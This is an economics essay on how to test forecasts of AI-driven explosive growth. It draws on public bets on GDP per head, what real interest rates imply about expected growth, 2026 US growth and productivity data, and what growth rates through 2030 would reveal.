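In August 2026 Ben Moll, who considers double-digit growth extremely unlikely in the near future, bet against even faster growth. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll's side loses if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, American real GDP per head is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Using the earlier peak means that a rebound from a recession doesn't count as fast growth. Only humans count in the population, even if statisticians someday include AI systems.

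The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. At these 4-to-1 odds, the fast-growth side breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20 percent.

The 20 percent is the bet's break-even probability, not a forecast that both sides share. If money were worth the same to them whichever side won, MacAskill would want the bet at any probability above 20 percent and Moll at any below it. But if fast growth made everyone much richer, the money MacAskill's side won would be worth less to them. Albanie and Cohen therefore have reason to bet only if they put the chance somewhat above 20 percent. MacAskill's case is different because his winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks.

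The wager is a good test of the ten-year forecast. If output per head grew 5 percent a year from the end of 2026 to the end of 2033, it would then have to grow 92 percent a year to reach ten times its 2026 level by the end of 2036. Even if it grew just under 15 percent a year, which would not trigger the bet, it would then have to grow 55 percent a year.

Moll could win the bet even if the estimate that output will grow tenfold in 20 years is right. That would take steady growth of only 12.2 percent a year, which is below the 15 percent threshold.

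Other wagers run longer. Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes one between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders, which Barnett wins if either inflation-adjusted world output or world energy use exceeds 130 percent of its previous yearly peak by 2043. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, the economist Bryan Caplan describes a bet running to the end of 2044 on whether AI will dramatically change the world, for better or worse. The sums are too small and the bettors too few to estimate a probability from these bets.

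### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

Bond markets involve far more money than wagers. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that if investors expected AI to bring very fast growth, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would already be high. People who expect to be ten times richer in 20 years have little reason to save now and good reason to borrow, so borrowers would have to offer savers a much higher return.

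The standard formula is

r = ρ + σg,

where r is the real interest rate, g is expected growth in consumption per head, ρ measures impatience, and σ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With ρ at 1 percent and σ at 1, growth of 2 percent gives a real rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. A tenfold rise over 20 years, if people were certain of it, would give about 13 percent.

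Fear of AI should have a similar effect, because people who think AI may kill everyone have less reason to save for old age. A high interest rate alone therefore wouldn't show whether investors expected abundance or disaster, but a low rate would be evidence that they expected neither soon.

In their original post, Chow and colleagues concluded from low 30- to 50-year real interest rates that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it. Real yields have risen since the start of the decade, but in 2025 the American government still paid only around 2.5 percent above inflation on 30-year bonds. That is close to the rate the formula gives for ordinary growth and far below 13 percent.

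A rise in interest rates wouldn't necessarily be due to AI either, because inflation and government borrowing can also push rates up. In NABE's *Economic Policy Survey* (2026), a September survey of 151 business economists, nearly half thought monetary policy was too loose to control inflation, and respondents named reducing the budget deficit as the government's top policy priority.

### Why low rates don't rule out fast growth

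The formula assumes that people know how fast the economy will grow. Rates respond much less to a mere chance of a boom. Suppose investors see a probability p of a tenfold rise in 20 years and otherwise expect 2 percent growth, which gives a multiple of 1.49. With the same values of ρ and σ, a bond that pays one dollar in 20 years, adjusted for inflation, is worth

1.01^(−20) × [p ÷ 10 + (1 − p) ÷ 1.49].

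| Chance of a tenfold rise | 20-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 5.9% |
| 100% | 13.3% |

A 20 percent chance of a tenfold rise adds only one percentage point to interest rates, because bonds are most valuable to investors if the boom doesn't happen. Inflation fears, government deficits and demand for safe assets could easily hide a change of that size. Low rates therefore strongly suggest that investors aren't confident of a tenfold rise, but they are only weak evidence against a 20 percent chance of one.

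The link between growth and saving may also be weaker than the formula assumes. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Having more of the same goods makes an extra dollar less valuable in the future, but new goods can make it more valuable. For example, someone who expects a treatment for ageing in 2045 has a good reason to save for it.

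People who expect AI to take their jobs may also save more, even if average income is about to rise sharply, and that would push interest rates down. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a competition for wealth that raises rates instead. Households try to own more capital before AI arrives, to get a larger share of the gains, and accept a lower return on it. They lend only at high interest rates, and one-year rates in the model reach 10 to 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent normally.

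Investors could also be wrong, as many forecasters have been about AI. A trader who expects rates to rise can bet against long-term bonds, but may lose money for years before they do. This makes it harder for a few well-informed investors to correct mispriced bonds.

### American growth in 2026

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). The government had revised its first estimate upwards, partly because of investment in AI. Growth in the second quarter was 1.5 percent, so the average over the two quarters was about 2.9 percent.

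GDP counts a new data centre as output when a company builds it, whether or not it later proves useful. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that the largest data-centre companies plan to invest $500 billion more than in 2026. That increase equals about 1.6 percent of American GDP. Some of the money will go to imported chips and foreign sites, which don't add to American output. Even if half of it did, the increase would raise growth by about 0.8 percentage points for a year.

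Construction raises growth only while spending on it keeps rising. Holding spending at the same high level adds nothing to growth, and cutting it reduces growth. Macroeconomists in the FT-Booth survey most often expected the next recession in 2029 or later, and named a collapse in AI spending as its most likely cause.

The output gained by using AI is harder to measure and probably much smaller so far. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI is involved in about 1.4 percent of human work in mid-2026. In their modest scenario for 2030, AI makes people 35 percent more productive at the work it is involved in. If the gain were already that large in mid-2026, their formula would give a total rise in productivity of about 0.25 percent, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the three and a half years since ChatGPT appeared.

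Official productivity figures are consistent with a small effect from AI. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the past two years.

Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, views the recent figures more favourably. He said in June that underlying productivity growth was accelerating and that AI could add about 1.5 percentage points (The National, 2026). Productivity is growing faster than it did in the 2010s, but part of the improvement began before firms made much use of generative AI. The figures could understate some gains because of the productivity J-curve, but not by enough for actual growth to be anywhere near 12 percent.

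A single good year for GDP would therefore be poor evidence of an AI boom. Musk's forecast of 4 percent growth in 2027 could come true largely because companies built more data centres. Output per hour is a better measure, especially in industries that buy AI instead of supplying it.

### What growth by 2030 would show

The world economy grows by about 3 percent a year. If that continues from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, output will be 13 percent larger. A tenfold rise by 2036 will then require growth of 44 percent a year, or 15 percent a year if the deadline is 2046. The table shows how much lower these rates would be if the economy grew faster in the first four years.

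| Yearly growth until 2030 | Needed afterwards for 10x by 2036 | Needed afterwards for 10x by 2046 | Needed afterwards for 100x by 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 44% | 15% | 32% |
| 5% | 42% | 14% | 32% |
| 10% | 38% | 13% | 30% |
| 15% | 34% | 12% | 29% |
| 25% | 26% | 9% | 26% |

The required rates assume that growth jumps to its new level in 2031 and stays there. If growth instead rose steadily from 3 percent, it would have to reach about 28 percent by 2046 to produce a tenfold rise, so even the least extreme of the high forecasts would end close to explosive growth.

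Four years of ordinary growth would be strong evidence against a tenfold rise in living standards by 2036, but only moderate evidence against one by 2046. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives each forecast a 20 percent chance today and thinks growth has a 95 percent chance of staying ordinary until 2030 if the forecast is wrong. If the 2036 forecast is right, that chance might be only 5 percent, so four ordinary years would cut the forecast's probability from 20 percent to about 1 percent. If the 2046 forecast is right, the chance might be 50 percent, so its probability would fall only to about 12 percent.

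Musk's ten-year forecast also depends on robots becoming numerous early. If the number of working humanoids grew at a constant rate from 10,000 in 2026 to a billion in 2036, there would be about a million by the end of 2030. If there were only 100,000 by then, the number would have to multiply by 4.6 every year to reach a billion by 2036.

The estimate of a tenfold rise in two decades is harder to test by 2030, because 5 percent growth would fit several views. It would show that economists' lowest estimates were wrong, but it is also close to Moll and Imas's baseline and to the "substantial" scenario of Korinek and colleagues. Better evidence for a tenfold rise would be output per hour growing by 4 or 5 percent a year for several years and still accelerating, with large gains in construction, health care and other physical work. If the gains stayed in software and offices, growth would probably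 fade once AI had taken over most of that work.

Growth of 2 to 2.5 percent through 2030 would fit most economists' forecasts. If AI could by then do most jobs cheaply but firms used it for few of them, that growth would suggest that adoption is as slow as those economists expect. It would be much weaker evidence if AI still couldn't do those jobs, because the economy's response to AI that can do them would still be unknown.
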